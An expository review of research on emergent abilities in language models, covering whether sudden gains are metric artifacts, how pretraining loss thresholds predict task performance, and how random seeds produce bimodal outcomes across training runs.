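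Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, found that the two measures did not reliably separate smooth tasks from sudden ones, so they also checked the curves by eye. Wei and colleagues relied on judgement from the start. Two of them sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand and agreed on 67 as emergent. Another 58 improved smoothly, 45 stayed flat for every model, and 40 fitted none of these descriptions. Wei and colleagues concede that "near-random" leaves room for subjectivity. The methods can also give different results. According to Berti and colleagues, Srivastava and colleagues found high breakthroughness on a task about chemical elements that Wei and colleagues classed as smooth.

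### Cross-entropy while accuracy sits at chance

Wei and colleagues took six tasks on which Google's LaMDA models showed a jump and plotted the cross-entropy of the correct answers beside the usual scores. The loss fell on all six tasks, even among models of up to about 27 billion parameters whose usual scores hardly differed from chance. This indicates that the small models were making some progress before the jump. Srivastava and colleagues had already seen the same pattern.

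On the three classification tasks, Wei and colleagues found that the log-likelihoods of the wrong options improved as well, so the correct option's improvement does not by itself show progress towards the answer. They attribute the pattern to larger models assigning less extreme probabilities. Suppose a question has two options, and a model puts 99 per cent on one of them but picks the right one only half the time. The average log-likelihood of the correct option is −2.31. A model that always gives each option 50 per cent gets −0.69, although it is no better at identifying the right option, and the wrong option's average improves by the same amount.

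The gap in probability between the right and wrong options separates knowledge from caution, and on these tasks it opened at about the scale where accuracy took off. Xia and colleagues found a similar pattern in Meta's OPT models. On six breakthrough tasks, the gap began to widen in the two largest models, just as accuracy started to climb. So on multiple-choice tasks, part of the smooth early improvement in cross-entropy has little to do with the ability that later appears.

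With free-text answers, log-likelihood can also rise in another way without any gain in the tested skill. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens gives the right one a log-likelihood of −10.8. If it learns only that the answer is a three-digit number, and each such number is one token, the log-likelihood rises to −6.8, though the model has learned no arithmetic. On the three generative tasks, Wei and colleagues also noticed an "elbow", a bend in the loss curve at the model size where the ordinary score jumped. If the jump were purely an artifact of the scoring, the loss curve should not bend there.

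### Are BLEU and ROUGE gentle enough?

Wei and colleagues then scored three generative tasks with every metric BIG-Bench provided, including BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, which give partial credit. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, counts how many of the output's words and short word sequences also occur in a reference answer. ROUGE, which comes from research on summaries, measures similar overlap. BLEURT is a neural network that rates how well an output matches the reference. Scores on all three tasks still jumped on every metric, and Wei and colleagues concluded that exact match could not fully explain the jumps.

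It does not follow that the jumps are independent of scoring, because partial credit can also be nonlinear. BLEU usually takes the geometric mean of four figures, the shares of matching sequences of one, two, three and four words. If each word is right with probability p, independently of the others, those shares are roughly p, p², p³ and p⁴, and their geometric mean is

$$\left(p \cdot p^2 \cdot p^3 \cdot p^4\right)^{1/4} = p^{2.5}.$$

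(This ignores chance matches and BLEU's penalty for short outputs.) BLEU therefore still curves upward as p increases, but much less sharply than exact match on a ten-word answer, which scales as p¹⁰.

The curve gets steeper if a model has to spell each word correctly. If words have five letters and errors are independent, raising the share of correct letters from 80 to 90 to 95 per cent raises the share of correct words from 33 to 59 to 77 per cent, and BLEU from about 6 to 27 to 53. Berti and colleagues list transliteration from the International Phonetic Alphabet (IPA), where the whole difficulty is spelling, among the tasks that jumped under partial credit.

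They also list modified arithmetic, on which BLEU and ROUGE give hardly any partial credit. Both metrics compare whole words, and the answer is a single number, so an answer with one wrong digit scores as low as a nonsensical reply. Wei and colleagues left out two other tasks, unscrambling words and copying text according to instructions, because word-level credit made no sense there, and the same reasoning would exclude arithmetic.

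Schaeffer and colleagues examined ROUGE-L-Sum, the variant of ROUGE that BIG-Bench uses. It finds the longest sequence of words that the output shares with a reference in the same order, allowing gaps, and merges the matches if there are several references. If one reference shares an output's first and second words and another shares its first, third and fifth, the output gets credit for four words. In simulations, a small rise in the error rate per token, from 5 to 10 per cent, made the score fall sharply. In theory, though, the metric should be close to linear when there is only one reference and errors are independent, because the shared sequence is then about as long as the number of correct words. ROUGE is therefore a more serious test than BLEU on tasks that meet those conditions. BLEURT is harder to judge, because no simple formula connects its ratings to the error rate.

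### Counting metrics without a base rate

Schaeffer and colleagues asked which metrics produce jumps. They argued that if abilities really emerged, the jumps should appear under any reasonable metric. Of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed possible jumps according to the emergence score. Wei's hand-made annotations included cases under four metrics, and two of these, multiple-choice grade and exact match, accounted for more than 92 per cent of the cases.

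These figures mean little unless we know how often BIG-Bench used each metric. In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) filtered its records to those whose preferred metric was exact match, multiple-choice grade or ROUGE-L-Sum, which kept 93 per cent of them. The other 36 metrics shared the remaining 7 per cent. About a third of BIG-Bench tasks count as emergent on Wei and colleagues' list, so a metric that applied to a single task would show no emergence about two times in three, whatever its shape. "At most 5 of 39" is close to what one would expect if most of the 39 metrics were rarely used.

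The 92 per cent is also less striking given how common the two metrics are. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022), which used BIG-Bench for a different purpose, describes a selection in which 57 of 67 tasks (85 per cent) had multiple choice or exact match as their metric. If the metric made no difference to emergence, these two would still account for roughly 85 per cent of the emergent cases.

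Matching that paper's task lists with Wei and colleagues' classification gives a fairer comparison. The paper names 55 of the 57 tasks, and Wei and colleagues call 27 of those 55 emergent. Of the ten tasks it discarded for using other metrics, only IPA transliteration is emergent. A split at least this lopsided in the same direction would arise by chance about 2% of the time. The metrics used by the 57 tasks therefore do seem to be associated with sudden gains, though the evidence rests on ten discarded tasks and doesn't show that the metric causes the jump. Task authors chose metrics to suit their tasks, and the ten include conversation, translating questions into database queries, and labelling Polish text, where performance may grow differently for reasons unrelated to scoring.

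Berti and colleagues also call Schaeffer and colleagues' emergence-score cutoff of 100 too strict, and suggest that scores from 20 to 100 might also qualify. Noise makes the cutoff even harder to reach on multiple-choice tasks. Suppose a series of models guesses on 500 four-option questions, and then one model scores 60 points above chance. If the guesses are independent, the typical step between guessing models is about 1.8 points, so even this clear jump gets an emergence score of only about 32.

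Schaeffer and colleagues also suspect that some reported jumps are flukes, because BIG-Bench has so many combinations of task, metric and model family. They put the number at about a million, but their own figures of 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 families give 88,000. Flukes are a reasonable worry for tiny tasks such as logical arguments, which has only 32 questions, so a score of 25 per cent has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. Luck cannot explain a large jump on a task with hundreds of questions.

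### LaMDA under the Brier score

A better test keeps the tasks and models the same and changes only the scoring. BIG-Bench published LaMDA's outputs, which made this test possible for that model. Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks on which LaMDA's performance jumped under multiple-choice grade, rescored them with the Brier score, and found that the jumps disappeared. Base rates cannot explain this result, because the tasks and model were the same under both scores. The sample is very small, though. Berti and colleagues count three tasks and say that one of them, matching Swahili proverbs with English ones, had shown no emergence under multiple-choice grade either. A model's Brier score can also fall without any gain in its knowledge.

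The two sets of tests barely overlap. Schaeffer and colleagues removed jumps from multiple-choice tasks by using a probability score, while Wei and colleagues found that jumps remained on generative tasks under scores that compare finished texts. Both results could be right, and neither supports a general conclusion about the 67 tasks. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, took a middle position in Quanta Magazine: "We can't say that all of these jumps are a mirage."

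### Wei's replies and what came later

In his blog post on the dispute, Wei argues that the right answer is often all that matters. For 15 + 23, an answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but he considers any rule for how much credit it deserves arbitrary. He also argues that because researchers build models to do well on benchmarks, a benchmark should measure the behaviour they care about. This is a good reason to report exact match, but it doesn't show whether the model's internal workings changed abruptly.

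Wei also points to cases where softer scores do little to smooth the curve. On modified arithmetic, cross-entropy is only slightly smoother than the error rate, and on IPA transliteration it still has a large kink. IPA transliteration is probably the hardest BIG-Bench case for Schaeffer and colleagues to explain, because the curvature of BLEU cannot produce a kink in cross-entropy. Wei also cites other work in which performance falls over several model sizes before it rises sharply. A transform that preserves the order of scores, such as the logit, cannot straighten such a curve, although scoring the outputs differently might.

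Wei also considers the objection that the jumps appear because too few models were tested, and that a denser series would show a continuous rise. He accepts that it might, but says the flat part would still give no warning of the rise. Xia and colleagues filled some of the gaps by testing OPT models at many points during training. On their breakthrough tasks, where improvement seemed sudden across finished models, scores rose gradually during training, although individual curves fluctuated a good deal. This counts against a discontinuous jump on those tasks, but it doesn't answer Wei's point about warning.

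Later studies with continuous scores have had mixed results, as two examples from Berti and colleagues' survey show. Gu and colleagues (2025) trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies and found sharp transitions in how much the models memorised, even when they measured validation loss. Sun and Wang (2025) compared thousands of models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transitions. But they pooled many model families, and if each family jumps at a different size, the average will rise smoothly.

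Wei's most demanding reply is that a smooth substitute score would matter a great deal if researchers could measure it on small models and use it to predict when exact match would jump in a large one. In 2023 he had seen no substantial evidence that they could. In his own study, cross-entropy improved before accuracy did, but it did not predict where accuracy would jump.

In the same year, Ye and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict BIG-Bench scores from the model family, its size, the task and the number of examples in the prompt. On records held out at random, it explained 94 per cent of the variation on emergent tasks and 95 per cent on the others. This is limited evidence that emergent abilities are predictable, because a random split lets the network learn from close neighbours of each test case, such as the same model on the same task with one more example in the prompt.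 When Ye and colleagues hid every result from the largest GPT-3 model, the share fell to 70 per cent. For the largest PaLM model it fell to 15 per cent, but PaLM came in only three sizes, so the network had just two smaller ones to learn from. Other researchers have since used probability scores from small models to forecast the accuracy of larger ones, which is the kind of evidence Wei had asked for.

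## Pretraining loss thresholds as another account of sudden gains

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted task scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. This changed the horizontal axis of the usual chart, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues changed the vertical axis by scoring answers differently. On some tasks, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold. The threshold remained on the two tasks that Du, Zeng and colleagues rescored with continuous metrics.

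Model size is a poor guide to how much a model has learned, because it leaves out the training text. Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA can beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, although it was trained with less compute. Du and colleagues credit the larger number of training tokens and better filtering. Compute is a poor guide too, because DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling laws show that the same compute gives different losses depending on how developers divide it between parameters and text. Pretraining loss reflects all these choices.

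Still, it isn't obvious that pretraining loss should predict task scores. A model's chance of giving a particular answer depends only on its loss on that answer, whereas pretraining loss is an average over the whole corpus, where few tokens resemble answers to exam questions. Two models could have the same pretraining loss and still differ in their loss on the task's answers.

### One curve for three sizes

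Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5 and 6 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens each, and a model with 32 billion parameters on 2.5 trillion. All three had the same tokenizer, the same architecture (close to LLaMA's) and the same corpus, with a 4:1 ratio of English to Chinese. The researchers saved a checkpoint (a copy of the model during training) about every 43 billion tokens and tested it on twelve tasks.

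A checkpoint from the middle of a run differs slightly from a finished model, because training programs usually make smaller and smaller updates as a run nears its end, which lowers the loss further. Du and colleagues therefore also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, matching each model's schedule of update sizes to its number of training tokens. These models had 300 million to 6 billion parameters and were trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens.

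When the researchers plotted scores against loss, the three large models fell on the same curve. On TriviaQA, for example, two of them scored similarly at a loss of about 2.0. The 28 smaller models also largely fell on one curve per task. When the researchers plotted the large models' scores against compute instead, the curves separated on most tasks.

Eight of the twelve tasks improved from the first checkpoints onward. The other four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, the maths word problems of GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, all three models scored at the level of guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved gradually. None of the 28 smaller models scored clearly above guessing on any of the four.

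The table gives the correlations between loss and score across the checkpoints of the three large models. Spearman's coefficient measures how consistently the score rises as the loss falls, whatever the shape of the curve. Pearson's measures how close the points are to a straight line. For both coefficients, −1 indicates a perfect relationship of the kind measured, with the score rising as the loss falls.

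| Kind of task | English test | Spearman | Pearson | Chinese test | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | TriviaQA | −0.996 | −0.994 | NLPCC-KBQA | −0.984 | −0.982 |
| Likely continuation | HellaSwag | −0.996 | −0.994 | ClozeT | −0.986 | −0.985 |
| Reading comprehension | RACE | −0.977 | −0.963 | C3 | −0.988 | −0.993 |
| What a pronoun refers to | WinoGrande | −0.978 | −0.988 | CLUEWSC | −0.947 | −0.972 |
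| Exams | MMLU | −0.804 | −0.903 | C-Eval | −0.831 | −0.884 |
| Maths word problems | GSM8K | −0.975 | −0.874 | GSM8K-Chinese | −0.948 | −0.829 |

These coefficients are weaker evidence than they seem, because loss and scores both improve during training and would correlate strongly even if nothing else connected them. The better evidence is that models of different sizes fall on the same curve, which Du and colleagues judged from the charts.

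Spearman's coefficient can give a rough estimate of the share of checkpoints in the flat stretch. Suppose the weakest share f of checkpoints score at random around one level, and the rest are in perfect order above them. The coefficient is then about −(1 − f³). For MMLU, this gives f = 0.58. The share should be similar for GSM8K, which was tested on the same checkpoints and also has a threshold of about 2.2, but the GSM8K coefficient gives only 0.29. Noise in the MMLU scores above the threshold could explain part of the difference. GSM8K scores may also have already been rising slowly in the region that looks flat on the chart.

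### Brier scores and hedging

Multiple-choice accuracy is all-or-nothing, so Du and colleagues rescored the checkpoints on MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The average probability that the model gave to the correct option stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold and then rose. The Brier score, for which lower is better, was already falling before the threshold and fell sharply past it. Du and colleagues argue that the early fall can happen without any progress on the task, although it looks like the gradual progress that Schaeffer and colleagues would predict.

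Multiplying out the squares in the Brier score gives

$$B = \sum_j p_j^2 \;-\; 2\,p_{\text{correct}} \;+\; 1,$$

where p_j is the probability given to option j. On a single question with four options, a confident right answer scores 0, a uniform guess 0.75 and a confident wrong answer 2. Now take a model whose probabilities have nothing to do with the question. Each of the four options is correct equally often, so the average of p_correct is 1/4 whatever the model does, and the average Brier score is

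$$B = \sum_j p_j^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

A model that always puts all its probability on option A therefore scores 1.5. It scores 1.02 with 70 per cent on A and 10 on each of the others, 0.78 with 40 per cent on A and 20 on each of the others, and 0.75 with 25 per cent on every option, which is the best score available without reading the question. The model has halved its Brier score only by spreading its probability more evenly, and its accuracy and the average probability it gives the correct option are still 25 per cent.

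Du and colleagues are too strict in concluding that no improvement in Brier score above 0.75 should count as real progress. A model that puts all its probability on one option and is right 40 per cent of the time scores 0.6 × 2, or 1.2. This is worse than the score for uniform guessing, even though the model picks the correct option more often than chance. The average probability of the correct option would show this, since it would be 40 per cent instead of 25. In Du and colleagues' models that average did not move before the threshold, so hedging is the better explanation for the early fall in their Brier scores.

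The same argument weakens one of the main results against emergence. Schaeffer and colleagues removed the jumps in LaMDA's BIG-Bench scores by switching to the Brier score. Du and colleagues suspect, but did not confirm, that the published values are Brier scores divided by the number of options, because the smallest model's score on the Swahili proverbs would otherwise be implausibly good. If they are right, uniform guessing would score 0.25 with two options, 0.1875 with four and 0.16 with five, and only the largest LaMDA model does better. The smooth curves would then partly show smaller models learning to spread probability more evenly across the options.

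### What a flat score can hide

The results on MMLU and C-Eval count against the simplest version of the metric explanation. The average probability of the correct option has no cut-off, yet it stayed flat, and rescaling can't turn a flat line into a slope. The question format doesn't seem to be the cause either, because RACE also consists of multiple-choice exam questions with solved examples in the prompt, and it improved from the start. Du and colleagues suggest that difficulty explains the difference, since RACE supplies the passage that contains the answer, whereas MMLU requires knowledge from many fields.

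A continuous score can still be insensitive. Suppose a model gives the correct option e^d times as much probability as each of the three wrong ones. The correct option then gets

$$p_{\text{correct}} = \frac{e^{d}}{e^{d}+3}.$$

If the advantage d doubles at each step from 0.025 to 0.8, this probability goes from 25.5 per cent to 25.9, 26.9, 28.9, 33.2 and 42.6. On a chart, the curve would look flat at first and then steep, even though d grows by the same factor each time. Small tests make the early gains even harder to see. Near 25 per cent accuracy, the standard error is about 0.4 points on MMLU's 14,042 questions and 1.2 points on the 1,346 questions that Du and colleagues took from C-Eval. A gain of one point could therefore be detected on MMLU but not on C-Eval.

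Du and colleagues did not apply continuous scores to the two maths tests, where the model writes out its working in free text and gets credit only if its final answer matches exactly. Schaeffer and colleagues had blamed this kind of scoring for apparent jumps. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way to detect improvement on GSM8K while ordinary scores were still flat. They gave each model a worked solution with some of the words masked, and varied the share left visible. Their main set of models ran from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs of training compute. Without hints, scores stayed near zero up to about 10²² FLOPs. With half the words visible, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs upward scored above 7 per cent, and accuracy rose smoothly with compute.

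Hints that reveal part of the solution show that models scoring near zero on GSM8K can still differ in some relevant ability. But completing a partial solution is easier than finding one, so the small models may be improving at reading and copying more than at reasoning. The hints therefore don't show that the models were gradually learning to solve the problems unaided.

### The definition and the threshold in model size

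Du and colleagues use their results to redefine emergence. On their definition, an ability is emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower pretraining loss have it. They rescale performance so that guessing counts as 0, and write it as

$$\text{performance} = \begin{cases} f(L) & \text{if } L < \eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where η is the threshold and f rises as the loss L falls. The formula allows a jump at η but doesn't require one. If f starts from zero, the curve has a corner there, flat on one side and sloping on the other. Du and colleagues describe scores that climb gradually past 2.2, which fits a corner better than a jump.

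Whether an ability meets the definition depends heavily on the range of losses that researchers examine. The tokenizer in the study has about 65,000 tokens, and a model that spreads its probability evenly over them has a loss of log 65,000, or 11.1. Such a model can't answer trivia questions or follow a story, so almost every ability is absent at some high loss and present at a lower one. When Du and colleagues say that eight tasks improved from the beginning, they mean from the first checkpoint, after the models had trained on tens of billions of tokens. Those tasks may also have had thresholds, at losses above the range on the charts.

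To connect their definition with the older one, Du and colleagues combine it with the power law for models trained on a fixed amount of text:

$$L(N) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Here N is the number of parameters, L_∞ is the floor that the loss approaches as models grow, and N₀ and α are positive constants. The ability appears when L(N) < η, which means that (N₀/N)^α must be smaller than η − L_∞. Solving for N gives the threshold in model size:

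$$N > N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}.$$

In a hypothetical model family with N₀ at 100 million, α at 0.3 and a loss floor of 1.7, loss reaches 2.2 at about 1 billion parameters. If more training text lowers the floor to 1.6, 550 million parameters are enough. If poorer training raises the floor to 2.1, 215 billion are needed, and with a floor of 2.2 or higher, no model in the family reaches a loss of 2.2. One loss threshold can therefore correspond to very different model sizes. This might explain why GPT-3 and LaMDA improved suddenly on arithmetic at different sizes, but comparing their published losses can't test this because the two models had different tokenizers and training text.

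The power law relating loss to model size is smooth, so a corner in the plot of score against loss cannot become a jump in the plot of score against size. If the score has only a corner at η, a jump in the plot against size must come from a steep rise just beyond η or from wide gaps between the sizes of the models tested.

Berti and colleagues point out that Du and colleagues' evidence linking abilities to loss thresholds is correlational, and they suspect that some common cause both lowers the loss and produces the ability. They see a possible mechanism in experiments by Gu and colleagues, who trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies. Gu and colleagues treat a model as having limited capacity, which training allocates to whatever reduces the loss most. In a small model, general web text uses up all the capacity, and the model memorises almost none of the biographies even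 after seeing each fact thousands of times. Once the model is large enough, or the biographies make up enough of the mixture, giving some capacity to the biographies reduces the loss more than giving it to web text, and the model abruptly starts memorising them. On this account, thresholds are real but depend on what else is in the training text.

### LLaMA, Pythia and a synthetic recall task

Du and colleagues looked for the same pattern in models that other groups had trained. For LLaMA, they read losses and scores off Meta's published charts, which covered four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters and six tests of question answering and common sense. Most points fell on a single trend, but while its loss was above 1.8, the 65-billion-parameter model scored worse than smaller models with the same loss. Du and colleagues think Meta may have smoothed its curves by blending each point with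 earlier ones, which distorts the start of a curve most, and the odd points all come from the first tenth of training. They could not confirm this because they had no access to the checkpoints. The effect could also be real, since a larger model reaches a given loss after training on less text, which may have included fewer of the facts needed for the tests.

In Pythia, a set of open models with published checkpoints, models of different sizes again followed the same curve on six tasks. But neither Pythia nor LLaMA can be used to test the threshold, because the largest Pythia model does no better than chance on MMLU and GSM8K, and Meta did not publish LLaMA's scores on those tests during training. Du and colleagues also saw clear turning points on three BIG-Bench tasks, but with their own three models. The evidence for a shared threshold of 2.2 therefore comes only from one laboratory's models,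 trained on one corpus.

Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) ran an independent test in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*. They trained small transformers to predict sequences of vectors, each sequence following its own hidden rule. Every training example interleaved pieces of several sequences, with a label showing which sequence each piece belonged to. When a label reappeared, the model had to recall the matching sequence and continue it. Squared error was both the training loss and the test score, so the scoring was not all-or-nothing.

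Even so, the models abruptly learned to predict the first vector after a repeated label late in training. They learned to predict the second vector much earlier. Daniels and colleagues compared four model sizes and found that larger models made these gains after fewer training examples, but that each gain came at nearly the same pretraining loss across sizes. The first-vector ability appeared at a loss of about 0.065 and the second-vector ability at slightly more than 0.1. In one comparison, the smallest model acquired the first-vector ability at a loss about 0.02 higher than the others, a large discrepancy on this scale. The experiment supports the idea of loss thresholds, but not of one threshold for many abilities, since two closely related skills had different ones.

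Daniels and colleagues also tested checkpoints of OLMo 2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, on translation from English to Spanish. Each prompt contained two solved examples. When the examples were labeled with the meaningless letters X and Y, success on the first token of the translation rose suddenly after about 50,000 training steps. When the labels were the names of the languages, the early checkpoints did much better, and the first token was no longer harder than the second. The early checkpoints could already translate, but two examples with meaningless labels were not enough for them to identify the task. Because each checkpoint had the same pretraining loss under both prompts, a loss threshold can depend on how the prompt presents the task.

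### Equal loss with unequal abilities

Loss can serve as a common axis for all language models only if models with equal loss have equal ability, even when their training set-ups differ. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the tokenizer and the corpus are obstacles to this.

The tokenizer is the easier one to correct for. Suppose a second tokenizer splits the same text into 20 per cent more tokens. If a model gives the whole text the same probability as before, its total loss is unchanged but is divided among more tokens, so a loss of 2.2 per token becomes 1.83. Dividing the total by the number of bytes in the text removes this effect. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLMs on the Line* when they compared models with different tokenizers. Using more than 6,000 checkpoints, they examined how the loss on ordinary text relates to the loss on the correct answers of standard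 tests. Changing the tokenizer made little difference to this relation, and neither did replacing the transformer with Mamba, a quite different kind of network.

Changing the training corpus made a large difference to loss on MMLU. One of their Mamba models had trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and another on C4, a general web collection. Both had 421 million parameters, and their average losses on five collections of ordinary text were nearly the same, 3.63 and 3.61. On the correct answers of MMLU, the FineWeb-Edu model's loss was 2.14 and the C4 model's was 5.04. Part of that gap may come from familiarity with the style of exam questions, and models this small usually score near chance on MMLU. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, a Mamba model's loss fell along a regular curve although its accuracy never rose above chance.

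Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, treat the link between loss and ability as a working assumption for comparing architectures trained on the same data, and warn that changing the data breaks the link. They checked the assumption on small transformers with normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range, either before or after each main operation. Both designs followed the same trend between loss and accuracy on several easy tests.

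The order of training data also mattered in a study of Basque. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, continued the pretraining of Meta's Llama 2 models, whose original training data contained almost no Basque. They trained one version on Basque alone and the other on a mixture with 20 per cent English, then measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. For the 13-billion-parameter model, perplexity on Basque text was 2.79 without English and 2.82 with it. Accuracy on Basque multiple-choice tests was 35.2 per cent without English and 42.5 per cent with it, so the model with the slightly lower loss did much worse.

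In the version with 7 billion parameters, Basque accuracy jumped by eight points between steps 2,000 and 4,000 when the training text included English. Without English, no such jump occurred. Elhady and colleagues traced the failure to the first few steps, in which the model lost most of its ability to infer a task from examples in the prompt. They detected this loss with a continuous score, which compared the perplexity of right and wrong answers, long before accuracy differed between the models trained with and without English. Adding English only during the first tenth of training worked about as well as adding it throughout.

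This result shows that Basque loss alone is not enough to predict Basque ability. It is weaker evidence against Du and colleagues' claim, which is about average loss on a corpus that stays the same throughout training. The model trained only on Basque may well have become worse at predicting English, and a loss averaged over both languages could have reflected that.

Exceptions also occur when the language and corpus stay the same. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, studied networks in which only some of the parameters process each token. Among models with identical training loss, those that used more computation per token reasoned more accurately. Performance on tasks that rely on memory depended more on the total number of parameters. These results are a problem for the loss account, because maths word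 problems were among the tasks with a threshold and most leading models now have this kind of architecture. Du and colleagues had excluded such networks from their claim.

*Beyond Perplexity* (2026) compares several ways of saving memory during pretraining by restricting the weights or their updates to simpler matrices. Fira reached the lowest perplexity at every model size, but another method, CoLA, led on several groups of tasks at 130 and 350 million parameters. Still, across 90 checkpoints, task performance predicted from perplexity alone correlated with actual performance at 0.873 and 0.864 in two tests on held-out groups of models. Adding eight measures of the network's internal geometry raised these correlations to 0.913 and 0.895. Loss therefore captures most of the difference between such models, but a single loss threshold for all of them would have to be approximate.

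### Models after further training

Developers now train models a great deal more after pretraining, including with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. Two models that share a pretraining run but receive different amounts of reinforcement learning have the same pretraining loss, so a chart like Du and colleagues' would put them at the same horizontal position however much their scores differed. Measuring the loss on ordinary text again afterwards would not solve the problem, because reinforcement learning does not train the model to predict such text. Du and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for instruction tuning, which trains models to follow requests and can raise scores on MMLU and GSM8K. A single finished model can also score very differently depending on how long it may reason before it answers,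 as GPT-5 did on long multiplications.

A loss threshold could still matter as a condition for later training to succeed. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers has nothing to reinforce if the model never produces one. If lower pretraining loss raises the success rate from zero to one in a thousand, it may make this training possible, even though the change would be hard to see on an ordinary chart. Du and colleagues did not test this idea.

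Lower pretraining loss does not always make a model a better starting point for further training, either. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares groups of models of the same family and size, trained on the same number of tokens, that differ only in weight decay, a setting that keeps the weights small during training. Models with lower pretraining loss usually did better after further training, but in some groups a model with lower loss did worse. Very long pretraining can also hurt later results. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) found that the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model did worse after instruction tuning if it had been pretrained on more than 2.5 trillion tokens. The 7-billion-parameter model showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens.

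These two studies don't establish what happens under reinforcement learning at the scale of today's leading models. But if a freshly pretrained model scores at chance on a dangerous task, its pretraining loss gives a safety evaluator little reason to expect that it will still score at chance after months of further training.

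## Sudden gains across training runs that differ only in random seed

A number called the random seed determines a network's random initial weights and the random order of its training examples. Developers usually train a large model once, so each point on a chart of score against size comes from one seed. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained up to 250 copies of a model at each size and examined the distribution of scores in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, later retitled *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. On several tasks, most copies fell into either a low-scoring or a high-scoring cluster. The researchers argue that the share of copies in the high cluster can grow gradually with size even when the curve for a single seed jumps.

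Suppose every run scores either 5 or 95 per cent, and the chance of the high score rises with size as follows.

| Size | Chance of scoring high | Mean of many runs | Most common score | One series of single runs | Another series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 9.5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 15% | 18.5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 35% | 36.5% | 5% | 95% | 5% |
| 4 | 65% | 63.5% | 95% | 95% | 5% |
| 5 | 85% | 81.5% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
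| 6 | 95% | 90.5% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

A researcher who trains one model per size has a 62 per cent chance of seeing a single leap of 90 points, at a size that depends on luck. In 37 per cent of cases the score drops at least once, which would hint that luck is involved. No rescaling removes the leap, because a series with only two values still has only two values after a logit or any other transform. The mean over many runs changes linearly with the chance of success, whichever transform the researcher uses, but estimating that mean takes many runs. At size 3, the average of 20 runs has a standard error of about 10 points, and the average of 200 has one of about 3.

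### Tasks, sizes and clusters

Zhao and colleagues used two synthetic tasks, one task in artificial English, and MMLU.

| Task | What the researchers varied | Runs per setting |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | Width from 64 to 1,024; depth from 1 to 8 layers | 250 |
| Addition | Width from 64 to 768; depth from 1 to 12 layers | 200 |
| Forming questions | Depth from 3 to 6 layers; mix of training sentences | 80 |
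| MMLU | Share of exam questions in the training text; two model sizes | 80 (smaller model), 20 (larger) |

The counting and addition tasks both test whether a model's method works beyond the lengths seen in training. In the counting task, the model receives two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and must write every number from one to the other. It trains on sequences of up to 30 numbers and is tested on sequences of 60. In the addition task, it trains on numbers of up to 35 digits and is tested on numbers of 40. It writes the answer starting from the last digit, with labels that mark each digit's position.

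On addition, the smallest models failed in every training run. At larger sizes, some runs began to succeed almost completely while others still failed, and at still larger sizes most succeeded. The most common score jumped at one size, but the mean rose more evenly. The share of runs with accuracy above 20 per cent also rose gradually, except for a sharp increase between two and three layers.

The high cluster still appeared abruptly, near the top of the scale, rather than splitting off slowly from the low one. This happened at three layers or at a width of 128, well before most copies succeeded. Zhao and colleagues take these sizes as the minimum capacity for the task. The evidence for a sharp minimum is limited, because 200 failures out of 200 are compatible with a success rate of up to about 1.5 per cent, and going from a width of 64 to 128 roughly quadruples the number of parameters.

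For counting, the researchers plotted the seed with the most sudden curve beside the seed with the most even one. These are extremes out of 250, so they show what can happen by luck, not what usually happens. Each curve is in effect an arbitrary series of draws, because the same seed number produces unrelated starting weights in models of different sizes. As four-layer networks grew wider, their mean accuracy on counting fell before it rose again. It fell because a smaller share of the copies succeeded, though the successful ones kept improving throughout.

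The question-forming task shows that a low score does not always mean that a model lacks an ability. The model must turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question. English moves the auxiliary of the main clause, "does", but a cruder rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first. The training questions fit both rules, and the test uses only sentences on which they give different answers. Three-layer models formed a single cluster around 70 per cent. Most six-layer models scored 100 per cent and some scored 0, so the larger models applied a rule more consistently, whether or not it was the right one. Averaging over seeds does not always produce a gradual curve. In this task the mean jumped from near 0 to about 80 per cent once sentences that favour the correct rule made up a tenth of the relevant training text.

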